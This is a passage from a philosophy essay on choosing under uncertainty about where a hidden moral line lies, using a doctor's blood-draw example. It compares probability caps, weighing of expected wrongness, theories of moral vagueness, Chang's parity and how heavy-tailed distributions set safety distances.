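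The usual objection to a fixed limit is that any particular figure is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how going to a football game could be perfectly fine when there is a 27% chance that going breaks a promise, but strictly prohibited at 28%. Averaging over the possible cutoffs replaced a sharp change at an unknown point with a gradual one, and a fixed limit brings back a sharp change at a point the agent chooses. Making the limit vague, at roughly 1%, would not help an epistemicist, who believes that a vague limit has an exact position nobody knows. The agent would then be unsure whether a 1.1% chance was over the limit, and would need a further rule for acting on that doubt.

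A cap also has to apply to the total chance of having crossed, *F*(*x*), rather than to the amount each step adds. In the base example, an agent who moves forward a tenth of a unit at a time never adds more than 0.4% to her chance of crossing in a single step, so a 1% cap on each step would let her go past 100.

A less obvious mistake is to ignore each possible position of the cutoff that has a small enough credence. Barrington illustrates the problem with two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a nearby building, and each ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. Boris's missile could hit only one building, containing 100 people, so he can't ignore the danger and may not fire. Doris's could hit either of two buildings, one containing 99 people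 and the other 101, with a 0.2% chance for each, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. The same would happen with a hidden line if the scale were divided finely enough. If the agent in the base example divides it into slices a fifth of a unit wide, each slice has less than a 1% chance of containing the cutoff, and if she ignored every slice for that reason, she would ignore the line altogether.

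### The two skiers

Even a cap on the total chance has problems when there is more than one act. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) gives the best-known case. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. Under the marksman's moral theory, she should kill culpable attackers to defend their victims, but she is absolutely forbidden to kill someone who endangers others innocently. She can't tell whether the skiers know they are endangering anyone.

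Suppose her cap is 5% and she thinks each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot, considered alone, is permissible. But the probability that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so if she shoots both, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is 7.84%, which is over the cap. Philosophers call this a failure of agglomeration, because acts that are permissible separately are not permissible together.

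If she judges each shot on its own and ignores the total, the cap lets her kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which seems absurd. Killing both with one bullet, if she were a good enough shot, would be a single act with a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, so the cap would forbid it.

Two acts can each be permissible but wrong together. In Huemer's example, a bomb disposal expert can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both makes it explode, so she may cut one only if she leaves the other alone. By contrast, each shot at the skiers would save ten people and carry a 4% risk whether or not the marksman fires the other. Huemer thinks that if two acts are each permissible whether or not the other is done, doing both should be permissible.

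A defender could reply that the cap covers everything an agent does taken together, so the first shot uses up most of her allowance. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the cap, they would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials, so the rule would forbid the whole system. If each juror instead counts only her own past verdicts, the standard of proof will vary from juror to juror. Someone who once voted to convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence might now need 99% certainty, while a first-time juror on the same jury needs only 95%.

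Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, considers rules that condemn an act for its own risk, whatever the alternatives. He proves that if such a rule allows some risks and forbids others, then in a varied enough world some permissible acts will add up to a forbidden one. He also finds that such a rule gives no guidance when it forbids every option. Suppose the agent in the base example has to choose between 90, where the chance of having crossed is 16%, and 100, where it is 50%. A 1% cap forbids both and gives her no reason to choose 90.

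### Replies on behalf of the cap

The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply to the skier case that each person has a claim not to be wronged, and that the cap limits the risk an agent imposes on that person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each skier faces a 4% chance of being killed though innocent, and shooting the other skier doesn't increase it. The marksman may therefore shoot both, with one bullet or two. Courts may also go on trying people, since each defendant's risk of wrongful conviction stays low.

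This is the most natural reply, but it has an ugly consequence. Huemer imagines Joe, a soldier in a just war, whose rule forbids any act that has more than a 10% chance of wrongly killing any given person. Joe can end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Shooting the brother exceeds the limit, but using the computer does not, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying. If these are Joe's only options, the rule requires him to use the computer.

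Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks for the answer in the nature of risk rather than the nature of rights. He distinguishes a conception of risk based on probability from one based on what is normal. The second seems unlikely to help with a hidden line, because a cutoff at 500 ml would be no more abnormal than one at 600 ml.

Tarsney defends judging each choice separately. Deontologists typically say that a person should not tell one lie even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. If they don't add up violations across choices, he thinks, they have no reason to add up risks across choices either. He also denies that there is only one choice because there is only one bullet. He compares the case to pressing a button that both sends a friend a white lie and steals money for charity, which decides two questions with one movement.

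This treatment doesn't work for one variation. If the marksman can't shoot the skiers separately, and must kill both with one bullet or leave both alone, she has only one choice to make, and its risk is 7.84%. So she may kill both with one bullet only if she could also have used two. Tarsney accepts this drawback, and argues that absolutists have to accept a similar one somewhere.

Tarsney's argument is itself a sorites. It seems permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people for certain. If so, a thousand agents may each do this once, for different groups of ten. Then one agent may do it a thousand times in her life, or a thousand times at once, or with a master button that carries out all thousand decisions. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is now about 99.996%. In the next case, there are no separate decisions, only the master button.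 In the one after that, the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and in the last, the agent also knows their names. She is now killing ten people she knows are innocent in order to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids. An absolutist who allows the first risk must refuse one of the later steps, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one to refuse is the step where a thousand decisions become one.

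### Where the figure might come from

Tarsney also answers the complaint that caps are arbitrary, using a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket doesn't always pay more, but it is just as likely to pay at least $1 and more likely to pay $2, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to take the first.

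Now suppose someone may have promised to help her friend Petunia paint her house this afternoon, when she would rather go to the game. Going to the game is worth 20 to her and painting is worth 5, but keeping a promise counts for more than any such benefit, and breaking one is worse than any such loss. If there is a 50% chance that she promised, painting gives her a 50% chance of the best result, keeping her word, and otherwise a result worth 5. The game gives her a 50% chance of a result worth 20 and a 50% chance of the worst result, a broken promise. At no level of value does the game have the better chance of reaching it, and at some it has a worse one, so painting dominates. If the chance that she promised falls to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting only a 49% chance, and the dominance disappears. This gives a cap of 50% with a reason behind it. (Tarsney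 notes that Catholic theologians had a name for the rule that a risky act must be more likely right than wrong: probabiliorism.)

In the base example, a 50% cap lets the agent go all the way to 100, the centre of her credence distribution, so her safety distance is zero. Tarsney admits that 50% is too lax for serious wrongs, since a judge should not be content with a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. He presents the cap as a minimum requirement that every deontologist should accept and that some may supplement with stricter rules.

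The argument may not give the doctor even this minimum. It depends on counting a kept promise as better than any benefit, not just as the absence of a wrong. If a safe draw of 400 ml is merely permissible and worth 4, it has no chance of being worth 6, while a draw of 600 ml has some chance unless it is certain to be wrong. Dominance then rules out only violations that are certain. Tarsney reports that when an agent is also uncertain about many other things that affect how good her options are, dominance can demand much more caution, with a limit that may be close to zero. But that limit is not fixed, because it varies with how serious the wrong is and how much benefit she must give up to avoid it.

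Lee-Stronach instead looks for decision rules that keep the absolute prohibition without setting a limit in advance. One rule he thinks succeeds caps the value of doing good when it competes with avoiding a wrong. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) likewise argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is never worth more than 100, no matter how many are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number justifies a risk of just under 10%, since 10% of 1,000 is 100. The 10% limit follows from weighing these values, and smaller benefits justify only smaller risks.

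The ceiling on the value of saving lives also causes a problem. Barrington describes Gary, who runs a charity and will save five million lives by getting to work. Driving one of his cars would save one more life on the way but cost a dollar more. Because the value of saving lives is already so close to its ceiling, the extra life adds almost nothing, and under the rule, Gary should keep the dollar.

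Lee-Stronach justifies a ceiling on the value of doing good by arguing that the worth of a benefit can depend on how someone obtained it. If a society becomes happy by torturing a child, its happiness may do little or nothing to justify the torture. Similarly, the doctor's tests would count for less if she had no right to take the blood. In the strictest form of this view, such benefits count for nothing. In the base example, going to *x* is then worth *x* multiplied by the chance of not having crossed. That product is largest at about 84, so the agent keeps a safety distance of 16 even if crossing carries no further penalty. With the usual penalty of 1,000, adopting the strict rule moves her stopping point by less than half a unit, because the penalty already outweighs any benefit she could lose.

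### Many acts under one line

The two skiers' intentions are separate facts, so the marksman could be right about one skier and wrong about the other. But if a single hidden cutoff governs a hundred acts that all stop at the same *x*, either all of them cross it or none does.

In the base example, the chance of having crossed is 4% at a position of about 82. The table compares repeated acts at that position with acts that each have a separate, independent 4% chance of crossing.

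| Number of acts | Chance of any crossing, one shared line | Chance of any crossing, independent risks | Expected number of wrongs in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4% | 7.84% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4% | 33.5% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 4% | 98.3% | 4 |

When several acts share one line, the chance that any of them crosses it equals the chance that the one going furthest does. So if each act meets a 5% cap, all of them together meet it too, however many there are. The objection from agglomeration therefore does not apply in this case, and the absolutist needs none of the replies to it.

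An absolutist should still worry about how many people she might wrong. Suppose each of a hundred acts has a 4% chance of being wrong. If the risks are independent, a few of the acts will probably be wrong. If the acts share a line, there is a 96% chance that none is wrong and a 4% chance that all hundred are. With a shared line, a cap on the chance of any crossing treats a hospital that draws the same amount from a hundred patients like a doctor who draws it from one. Acts after the first don't count against the cap, because they don't raise the chance of having crossed. Yet if the first act was over the line, each later one wrongs another person. An absolutist who cares about that could also limit the expected number of wrongs. A limit of 0.05 over a hundred acts would allow each act only a 0.05% chance of being wrong.

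Repeated draws from the same patient differ because their volumes add up. Two draws of 300 ml in one afternoon come to 600 ml. Each alone is certainly permissible, but together they have a 35% chance of being too much. As with the red and blue wires, the second draw is safe only if the doctor has not already made the first.

Real cases will often involve both kinds of doubt. Six hundred millilitres is a larger fraction of a small person's blood than of a large person's. Doctors may have one doubt about what fraction is too much, which applies to every patient, and a separate doubt about each patient's blood volume. Each additional patient brings another separate doubt but doesn't add to the shared one.

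### The penalty that a cap implies

An agent who follows a cap never states how bad crossing would be, but her stopping point implies a figure. Someone who weighs expected wrongness stops where *b* = *K*·*f*(*x*), so for any stopping point on the rising side of the curve, *K* = *b*/*f*(*x*) is the value that would have led her there.

With a cap of 1%, the agent in the base example stops near 77, about 23 units below the centre. The probability density there is about 0.00267, and 1/0.00267 is about 375. She therefore stops where she would if she weighed expected wrongness and thought crossing was about 375 times as bad as losing one unit of benefit.

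| Cap | Safety distance | Implied *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8 | 57 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 97 |
| 1% | 23.3 | 375 |
| 0.1% | 30.9 | 2,970 |

An absolutist will say that these figures misdescribe her, because she wouldn't exceed the cap however large the benefit. She is right, as changing the benefit shows. If each unit is worth 5 instead of 1, she still stops at 77 under the 1% cap, but the implied *K* rises to about 1,880, as though wronging someone became five times as bad because the benefits became five times as large.

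The cap also doesn't depend on how bad crossing is. If *K* is 10,000, someone who weighs expected wrongness against benefit stays about 35 units back. The agent with a 1% cap stays only 23 units back, which gains her 11 more units of benefit but adds about 97 units of expected wrongness. She could choose a stricter cap for more serious wrongs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's suggestion of different caps allows. But to choose it well, she would have to judge roughly how much more serious they are, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

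### The same rule in operations research

Planners in business and engineering routinely cap probabilities, using what they call chance constraints. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, study decisions such as scheduling equipment overhauls within a known budget of crew-hours. Nobody knows in advance how many hours a schedule will use, because that depends on which machines fail. Their rule picks the schedule with the best outcome among those whose chance of going over budget is within a tolerated level. The doctor, by contrast, knows the amount and is uncertain about the limit, but in both cases the rule caps the probability that the amount exceeds the limit.

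Requiring only that the expected cost stay within the budget can still leave a large chance of exceeding it. In Kim and Jang's experiments, several strategies with average costs inside the budget had more than a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. The hidden line is an even starker example. An agent who only stays below the cutoff's expected position could stop just short of 100, with almost a 50% chance of having crossed the line.

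Kim and Jang also face a version of the skier problem. The expected costs of a plan's stages add up to the expected cost of the plan, but the chance of an overrun can't be broken down by stage, so they judge each strategy as a whole. This works well for a planner with one budget and a fixed period. A moral agent has no such natural unit. She could total her risks over an afternoon, a career or a lifetime, or add them to everyone else's, and Huemer's juror example shows that this choice matters a great deal.

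As for the right level of tolerance, Kim and Jang leave it to the decision-maker. By varying the tolerated chance of an overrun, they trace a curve that shows how much benefit each extra bit of safety costs. In the base example, tightening the cap from 1% to 0.1% costs about 7.6 units of benefit. The slope of the curve at any point is the implied *K*, so someone who looks at it and picks a point has, in effect, put a price on crossing after all. (All these figures take the agent's estimate of the chance at face value.)

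A chance constraint alone gives an agent no reason to reduce the risk further once it is below the limit. If every further unit brings some benefit, the agent will go right up to the limit. Barrington raises a related objection to theories that treat small enough risks as zero. On such a theory, if Gary is choosing between two cars that are both safe enough, he has no reason to prefer the one that is far less likely to kill someone, even if it costs nothing extra. Under Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, the agent first discards every option whose expected violation of duty is too large, then weighs the remaining options, counting any remaining risk of a violation against them. The filter depends on both how bad a violation would be and how likely it is. If the highest chance it allows of killing one person is 1 in 10,000, the highest chance it allows of killing two is 1 in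 20,000.

With a filter equivalent to a 1% cap and a *K* of 1,000, the agent in the base example discards every option above 77 and then stops at 73, as she would have by weighing alone. The filter changes her choice only when each unit is worth more than about 2.7. Weighing alone would then take her past 77, but with the filter she stops at 77. For the doctor whose tests are worth 3 each, a filter equivalent to a 10% cap leaves only draws of up to 400 ml. She takes 400 ml and never weighs the 1,000 ml draw, which has a net value of 18.

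## The case that wrongness has no hidden line

Under both weighing and capping, the doctor's 35% figure for 600 ml is the chance that drawing that amount crosses a line. Philosophers who deny that there is a line hold that no fact, known or unknown, makes each amount between 300 and 1,000 ml simply permissible or simply wrong. If they are right, the doctor needs another way to choose.

In *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, Dunaway (2017) argues that people who face ethical vagueness should maximise expected moral value, but that which act does so depends on which theory of vagueness is true. An example from Williams shows how much the theory can matter.

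### The bower bird

Bower birds love blue things, so suppose that the value of a situation for a bower bird is the number of blue objects in it. The bird can peck to the right and create one clearly blue object, or peck to the left and create two borderline blue objects. If a hidden line separated blue from not blue, pecking left would be a gamble. Three other theories treat pecking left differently.

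On the gap view, a claim about a borderline case is neither true nor false. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this about whether some men are bald, and suggested that some moral questions might be similar. It isn't true of either new object that it is blue, so pecking left adds nothing and the bird should peck right. On the glut view, claims about borderline cases are both true and false. It is true that both objects are blue, so pecking left adds two. On the third view, truth comes in degrees. If each object is blue to degree 0.6, pecking left adds 1.2, which is more than one clearly blue object adds. If each is blue to degree 0.4, pecking left adds only 0.8, and the bird should peck right.

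These answers come from a rule that counts the objects for which "this is blue" is *true* (or, on the degree view, adds up how true it is of each object). In ordinary logic, that is the same as counting the blue objects, but someone who believes in gaps has to distinguish the two. For a borderline object, neither "this is blue" nor "this is not blue" is true. If "it is not true that this is blue" implied "this is not blue", the object would be both not blue and not not-blue, which is a contradiction. The rule about truth gives the bird a definite instruction even though "blue" stays vague.

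### The doctor's choice under each theory

We can do the same for the blood draws. Suppose that every draw from 400 to 900 ml is borderline, that each 100 ml is worth 1 as before, and that a draw carries a penalty of 12 if it is true that the draw is wrong.

| Theory | Penalty for a borderline draw | Best draw |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden line | 12 × the chance of crossing | 400 ml |
| Degrees | 12 × the degree of wrongness | 400 ml, if the degrees match her old chances |
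| Gaps | none | 900 ml |
| Gluts | the full 12 | 300 ml |

The gap and glut results depend on the wording of the rule. Suppose the doctor must instead make sure it is true that the draw is permissible. A gap theorist then has to stop at 300 ml, because it isn't true of any borderline draw that it is permissible, while a glut theorist can go on to 900 ml. Williams makes the same point about promises. Once gaps are allowed, a rule against breaking a promise differs from a rule against its being true that one breaks a promise. A defender of either view must therefore argue for one wording over the other, and that choice largely determines where the doctor should stop.

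The degree view, on which an act at *x* is wrong to a degree *w*(*x*) from 0 to 1, is a closer rival to the hidden line. The act is worth *bx* − *K*·*w*(*x*), the earlier formula with *w* in place of *F*. If the two curves coincide, the agent stops in the same place on either view, so we can't tell which view she holds from where she stops.

But there is no general reason for the curves to coincide. *F* describes one person's doubt. Two doctors with different evidence can reasonably have different versions of *F*, and each version can change quickly. The degree to which a 600 ml draw is wrong is supposed to be a fact about the draw, so if the doctors disagree about it, at least one of them is mistaken.

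It also matters what the degrees measure. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, points out that being a borderline case of wrongness differs from being wrong to some intermediate degree. When Darryl looks away from his daughter for 30 seconds, it is unclear whether he does anything wrong at all. A theory could drop that yes-or-no question and rank acts only as more or less wrong. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, mentions that such a theory would contain no moral vagueness, because it would have no vague term like "permissible". The doctor's calculation gives the same result on either reading of *w*, but if *w* measures how wrong an act is, she is certainly doing something a little wrong at 400 ml.

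### When the verdict itself is vague

So far the vague word has appeared in a rule that assigns values, but sometimes the vague question is whether the agent may do something. She then needs a rule for acting when the answer is unsettled. Williams tests such rules with another example about a present for the bird. Someone has promised to bring it something blue and has only a blue plastic spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Surely they should bring the spoon.

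Gap and glut theorists have trouble saying so. If a gap theorist allowed only acts that are truly permissible, she would forbid everything when all the options are borderline, which is useless as advice. She would do better to allow any act that isn't truly impermissible, but then she allows the fork as readily as the spoon. The glut theorist gets the same result by allowing any act that is truly permissible. In the doctor's case, both theorists would treat 900 ml the same as 300 ml.

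Williams thinks the degree view does best of the three here. Its natural rule is to choose an option that is permissible to the highest degree, which ranks the spoon above the fork and the fork above a red knife. But Williams briefly notes a flaw in this rule. The matching rule for ordinary uncertainty, "do what is most probably right", fails in cases like Jackson's, where it would have Jill risk John's life to cure his skin complaint. The degree rule can fail the doctor in the same way. Suppose that only the largest draw that doesn't wrong the patient counts as permissible. If the degrees match her old credences, 600 ml is permissible to degree 0.3, higher than any other draw, so the rule has her draw that much, with no safety distance. A degree theorist who wants to account for how bad it is to draw too much should apply the degrees to the penalty, as in the table, and not to the final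 verdict.

Williams also defends an account he calls mind-making. On this account, ordinary logic holds, so there is one correct way of making "permissible" precise, but which one is unsettled. The doctor therefore has to make up her mind. If she settles on 600 ml, she judges that 600 ml is permissible and resolves to treat later patients accordingly, which is more than picking between two equally good options.

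She needs the resolution because switching can leave her worse off whatever the right answer is. Suppose that on Monday she refuses to draw 500 ml, treating it as wrong, and forgoes 5 units of benefit. On Tuesday she treats drawing 500 ml as permissible and does so from a similar patient, gaining 2 units. If she had reversed the two decisions, she would have drawn 500 ml just as often and gained 3 more units.

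On this account, an act is allowed unless it is determinately wrong, so the doctor may draw up to 900 ml. Williams's reason is that nobody could condemn her for a borderline draw without taking a side on the same unsettled question. He adds that a moral agent will still bring the spoon, because choosing the fork relies on an arbitrary judgement that could easily have gone the other way, and moral agents avoid unreliable ways of doing the right thing when they can. By that standard the doctor should stay at 300 ml. But Williams doesn't say how much benefit she should give up for reliability, and once she has decided that 600 ml is permissible, she has no reason to draw less.

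The account explains a feeling that might seem to favour the hidden line. Schoenfield describes an apple called Kidd's Orange Red, whose colour is on the border between orange and red. Someone who has measured how the apple reflects light won't lie awake wondering whether it is red, but people do lie awake over whether an act is permissible. An epistemicist can say they are worried about a fact they don't know, but Williams can say they are uneasy because so much depends on a judgement they could just as easily have made the other way.

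### Where a gamble differs from a degree

When *w* and *F* coincide, a draw has the same average value on both views, but its actual value is uncertain only if there is a hidden line. With a hidden line, a 400 ml draw has a 95% chance of being worth 4 and a 5% chance of being worth −8. Its average of 3.4 beats the certain 3 from drawing 300 ml, but someone who dislikes risk might still prefer the certain 3. If the 400 ml draw is instead wrong to degree 0.05, it is worth exactly 3.4, so dislike of risk gives no reason to prefer the smaller draw.

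For a single draw, she could allow for her dislike of risk by using a larger *K*. With many draws, the difference between the two views is harder to adjust for. In the base example, the hundred acts at position 82 had a 4% chance of all being wrong together under one hidden line. If each is instead wrong to degree 0.04, the total wrongness is certain to be 4. Suppose a hospital measures badness as the square of total wrongness, so that large numbers of wrongs count more than proportionately. The expected badness is then 0.04 × 100², or 400, under the hidden line and 4², or 16, under degrees of wrongness. Because the hospital has 25 times as much reason to avoid the hundred acts under the first view, the choice between the views is more than a matter of words.

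The contrast is less clear on the version of the degree view that Williams prefers, where a claim's degree of truth is the share of acceptable ways of making its words precise ("sharpenings") on which it is true. Each sharpening draws one line, so on each either all hundred acts are wrong or none is. A degree theorist could average the squared cost across the sharpenings, which again gives 400. But she would then be treating the sharpenings as though one might turn out to be correct, and it is hard to see why she should if none is.

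The views also differ on how much finding the line would be worth. If an oracle told the doctor where the cutoff was, she would draw exactly that much. Her credences centre on 600 ml, so she could expect a value of 6 on average, which is 2.6 tests more than the 3.4 she expects from stopping at 400 ml without help. If she could learn only whether the cutoff is at 600 ml or above, she would draw 600 ml after a yes (a 65% chance) and 300 ml after a no. Her expected value would be 4.95, so even this hint is worth about one and a half tests. In the base example, an oracle would be worth about 30 units.

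If 600 ml is simply wrong to degree 0.35, and she knows it, an oracle could tell her nothing new. If she is unsure of the degree and thinks 0.2 and 0.5 equally likely, her expected penalty at 600 ml is still 4.2, but the possible penalties are 2.4 and 6 instead of 0 and 12, so she has less to gain from finding out.

No such oracle exists, and an epistemicist doesn't expect to find one. Gamester distinguishes indeterminate questions from ordinary moral doubt. Batman may not know whether the Joker's button is connected to explosives, but if he found out, he would know whether pressing it was wrong. With Darryl's 30 seconds, people who think the matter is indeterminate think that no further fact about the case would justify a verdict either way. An epistemicist can accept Gamester's explanation too, if it is restricted to facts that people can know. So both sides can agree that measuring the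 patient further is pointless, and they disagree only about the value of an answer that nobody can give.

People can pay for a ruling, but doing so is poor evidence that they believe in a hidden line. Zeller (2025), in *Against Metaphysics by Fiat*, imagines someone in charge of a ball game whose rules don't settle whether a ball that lands on the goal line is a goal. The person in charge makes it a goal by declaring it one. A hospital might likewise pay for a committee to set a maximum draw because it wants a line where there was none.

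An epistemicist can narrow these differences by adopting a graduated penalty. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) gives a reason to do so by arguing that if a tiny physical difference can decide whether an act is permissible, being permissible may matter less than people usually think. The doctor would then face a range of possible penalties instead of either the full penalty or none. She would still be gambling, and a shared line would still link the outcomes for all her patients.

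### A bonus that settles nothing

Chang's point that an extra penny does not decide between two charities is part of a more general argument, which bears on whether expected values can describe hard choices at all. In *Hard Choices*, Chang asks the reader to choose between apple pie and lemon sorbet by taste alone. A reader may find that neither tastes better, and that the pie is still not better than the sorbet after whipped cream improves it. If the two had tasted equally good, the improved pie would have been better than the sorbet. So the original pie was neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Chang herself concludes that the pie and the sorbet are "on a par", a fourth way for things to compare that she had defended in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002).

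The doctor can face the same problem. If the wrongness of crossing the line is 10 instead of 12, drawing 400 ml and drawing 500 ml are each worth exactly 3.5. Yet she might remain just as torn between them if the larger draw gave a slightly quicker result.

In *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, Flanigan and Halstead (2018) give an epistemicist's reply by comparing Francis, a painter, with Kate, a musician. In their view, as Francis improves, he becomes as creative as Kate at an exact point, but nobody can know where it is. People who say that neither is more creative have mistaken their ignorance of the ranking for the absence of one. Flanigan and Halstead also argue that sharp boundaries leave no room for parity. If Elton only just counts as creative and Freddie only just fails to, then Elton is more creative than Freddie, even though the comparison looks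 like one of Chang's hard cases.

Chang doubts that ignorance explains the dessert case, because people have authority over what tastes better to them. They lack that authority over which career is better, for example, but she argues that they can still be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and the two aren't equal. Raleigh, in *The argument from small improvement*, thinks this form of argument is a red herring. Its premise is that comparisons are transitive, and its conclusion is that some things can't be ranked as better, worse or equal. But one can just as well assume that everything can be ranked and conclude that transitivity fails.

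Flanigan and Halstead's reply preserves the hidden ranking but doesn't solve the doctor's problem. If she has exact credences about the ranking, she still has exact expected values, and a small bonus should still break a tie between them. An epistemicist has to give up some of that exactness, for example by using a range for *K*. Suppose the range runs from 8 to 12. At 8, drawing 500 ml is better by 0.2, and at 12, drawing 400 ml is better by 0.2. A bonus of 0.1 for the larger draw doesn't settle the choice, but a bonus of 0.3 does. This fits Chang's observation and keeps the hidden cutoff, as long as the doctor doesn't average over the range. Averaging would return her to 10 and a tie that any bonus would break.

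Chang has a separate reason for denying that hard choices are cases of vagueness. She thinks a borderline case can be settled by decree. If Herbert is borderline bald, someone can settle the matter by flipping a coin and calling him bald, whereas flipping a coin between two careers leaves the real question open. Zeller replies that the coin doesn't settle Herbert's case either. Herbert resembles bald people in some ways and people who aren't bald in others, and these resemblances are still reasons for and against calling him bald after the coin flip. Zeller adds that Chang's test would seem to rule out moral vagueness, because nobody can settle a borderline moral case by decree. That seems right about the blood draws, since if 600 ml is a borderline amount, the doctor can't make it acceptable by announcing that it is.

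If the doctor doesn't know which theory is right, she might split her credence evenly between the hidden line and the first version of the gap view and average the net values. The best draw is then 500 ml, with an average of 4.1. But mind-making gives her no single figure to average, because it leaves the value of a borderline draw unsettled. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, argue that the dominant views of choice under uncertainty about values can't be applied to someone who gives credence to theories of this kind. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to preferences that are themselves permissible. If the permissible preferences are exactly those with *K* from 8 to 12, the doctor may draw either 400 ml or 500 ml, but she can't justify stopping at 300 ml or going on to 600 ml.

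## How stakes and the spread of uncertainty set the distance

An agent who weighs benefits against expected wrongness continues until one more unit would add as much expected wrongness as benefit, which happens where *K*·*f*(*x*) = *b*. In the base example (a bell curve centred on 100, a standard deviation of 10, a benefit of 1 per unit and a penalty of 1,000), she stops about 27 units short of the centre. If crossing were a thousand times worse, she would stop 46 units short. That difference is small for such a large change in the stakes, and it depends on the bell curve. With another distribution that has the same centre and standard deviation, a penalty that large could keep her from acting at all.

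### Light tails and heavy tails

The bell curve has light tails. Its density falls faster and faster with distance from the centre, so retreating a few more units removes most of the remaining risk.

A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its density falls by the same proportion with each further unit from the centre, about 13% in this example. Student's *t* distribution has even heavier tails. Statisticians use it when they estimate a spread from a small sample, and the version with three degrees of freedom corresponds to a sample of four. Far from the centre, that version's density falls as the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance divides the density by about 16.

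At a distance *d* below the centre, the two densities are

Laplace: *f* = (1 / (*σ*√2)) · e^(−*d*√2/*σ*)

Student's *t*, three degrees of freedom: *f* = 2 / (*πσ*(1 + *d*²/*σ*²)²).

Setting *K*·*f* equal to *b* and solving for *d*, as before with the bell curve, gives the safety distances:

Bell curve: *d* = *σ*√(2 ln(*K* / (*bσ*√(2π))))

Laplace: *d* = (*σ*/√2) · ln(*K* / (*bσ*√2))

Student's *t*: *d* = *σ*√(√(2*K* / (*πσb*)) − 1).

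| Penalty *K* | Bell curve | Laplace | Student's *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 27.2 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| 10,000 | 34.6 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 46.0 | 79.0 | 158.5 |

Under the bell curve, the distance grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *K*, so each tenfold increase in the stakes adds less than the one before. Under the Laplace distribution, it grows as the logarithm of *K*, so each tenfold increase adds the same 16.3 units. Under Student's *t*, it grows as the fourth root of *K*, so once the stakes are high, each tenfold increase multiplies the distance by about 1.8.

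An agent whose uncertainty about the line follows a bell curve therefore needs only a rough estimate of *K*. If she can't tell whether crossing is a wrong of size 10,000 or 1,000,000, her stopping point is uncertain by only about 11 units, compared with 109 under Student's *t*.

In the top row, the heaviest tail calls for the least caution because all three distributions have the same standard deviation. A few very distant possibilities add a lot to a standard deviation, so a distribution that includes them must be more concentrated elsewhere. Student's *t* puts 82% of the credence within 10 units of the centre, while the bell curve puts 68% there. At 15 units below the centre, the bell curve's density is more than twice that of Student's *t*, but at 50 units below, Student's *t* has more than 600 times the density of the bell curve. When little is at stake, the agent stops fairly close to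 the centre, where the heavy-tailed distribution has the lower density. She stops far out when a lot is at stake, and there its density is much higher. The stopping points under the bell curve and Student's *t* coincide when *K* is about 1,200.

The low-stakes result is less robust than the high-stakes one. If we stretch Student's *t* until its middle half is as wide as the bell curve's, instead of matching the standard deviations, the distance at *K* = 100 is 15.6, almost the same as for the bell curve. At *K* = 1,000 it is 35.7.

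### When the best choice is not to act

A safety distance of 158.5 puts the stopping point at −58.5. If zero on the scale means doing nothing, the agent can't go below zero, so it should stay there.

In fact she should give up well before the formula puts her stopping point below zero. Student's *t* leaves about a 1 in 4,800 chance that the cutoff is below zero, in which case even the smallest act of this kind is wrong. She takes on that whole risk with her first step and can avoid it only by doing nothing. When *K* is about 51,000, her best stopping point is near 25, where the expected wrongness is also about 25, so acting is worth no more than not acting. If *K* is any higher, she shouldn't start, so her best choice jumps from going a quarter of the way up the scale to not acting at all.

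The same thing happens at a *K* of about 7 million for the Laplace distribution and around 5 × 10²² for the bell curve. Someone who is sure that a bell curve describes her uncertainty will therefore almost always find something she may do.

### Not knowing which tail is right

The doctor probably can't be sure of that. Her credence that the line is near 600 ml comes from comparing draws that seem clearly permissible with draws that seem clearly wrong. Those comparisons don't help her much in deciding whether the chance of a cutoff at 200 ml is one in a thousand or one in a million, and when the stakes are high, her choice depends on that difference.

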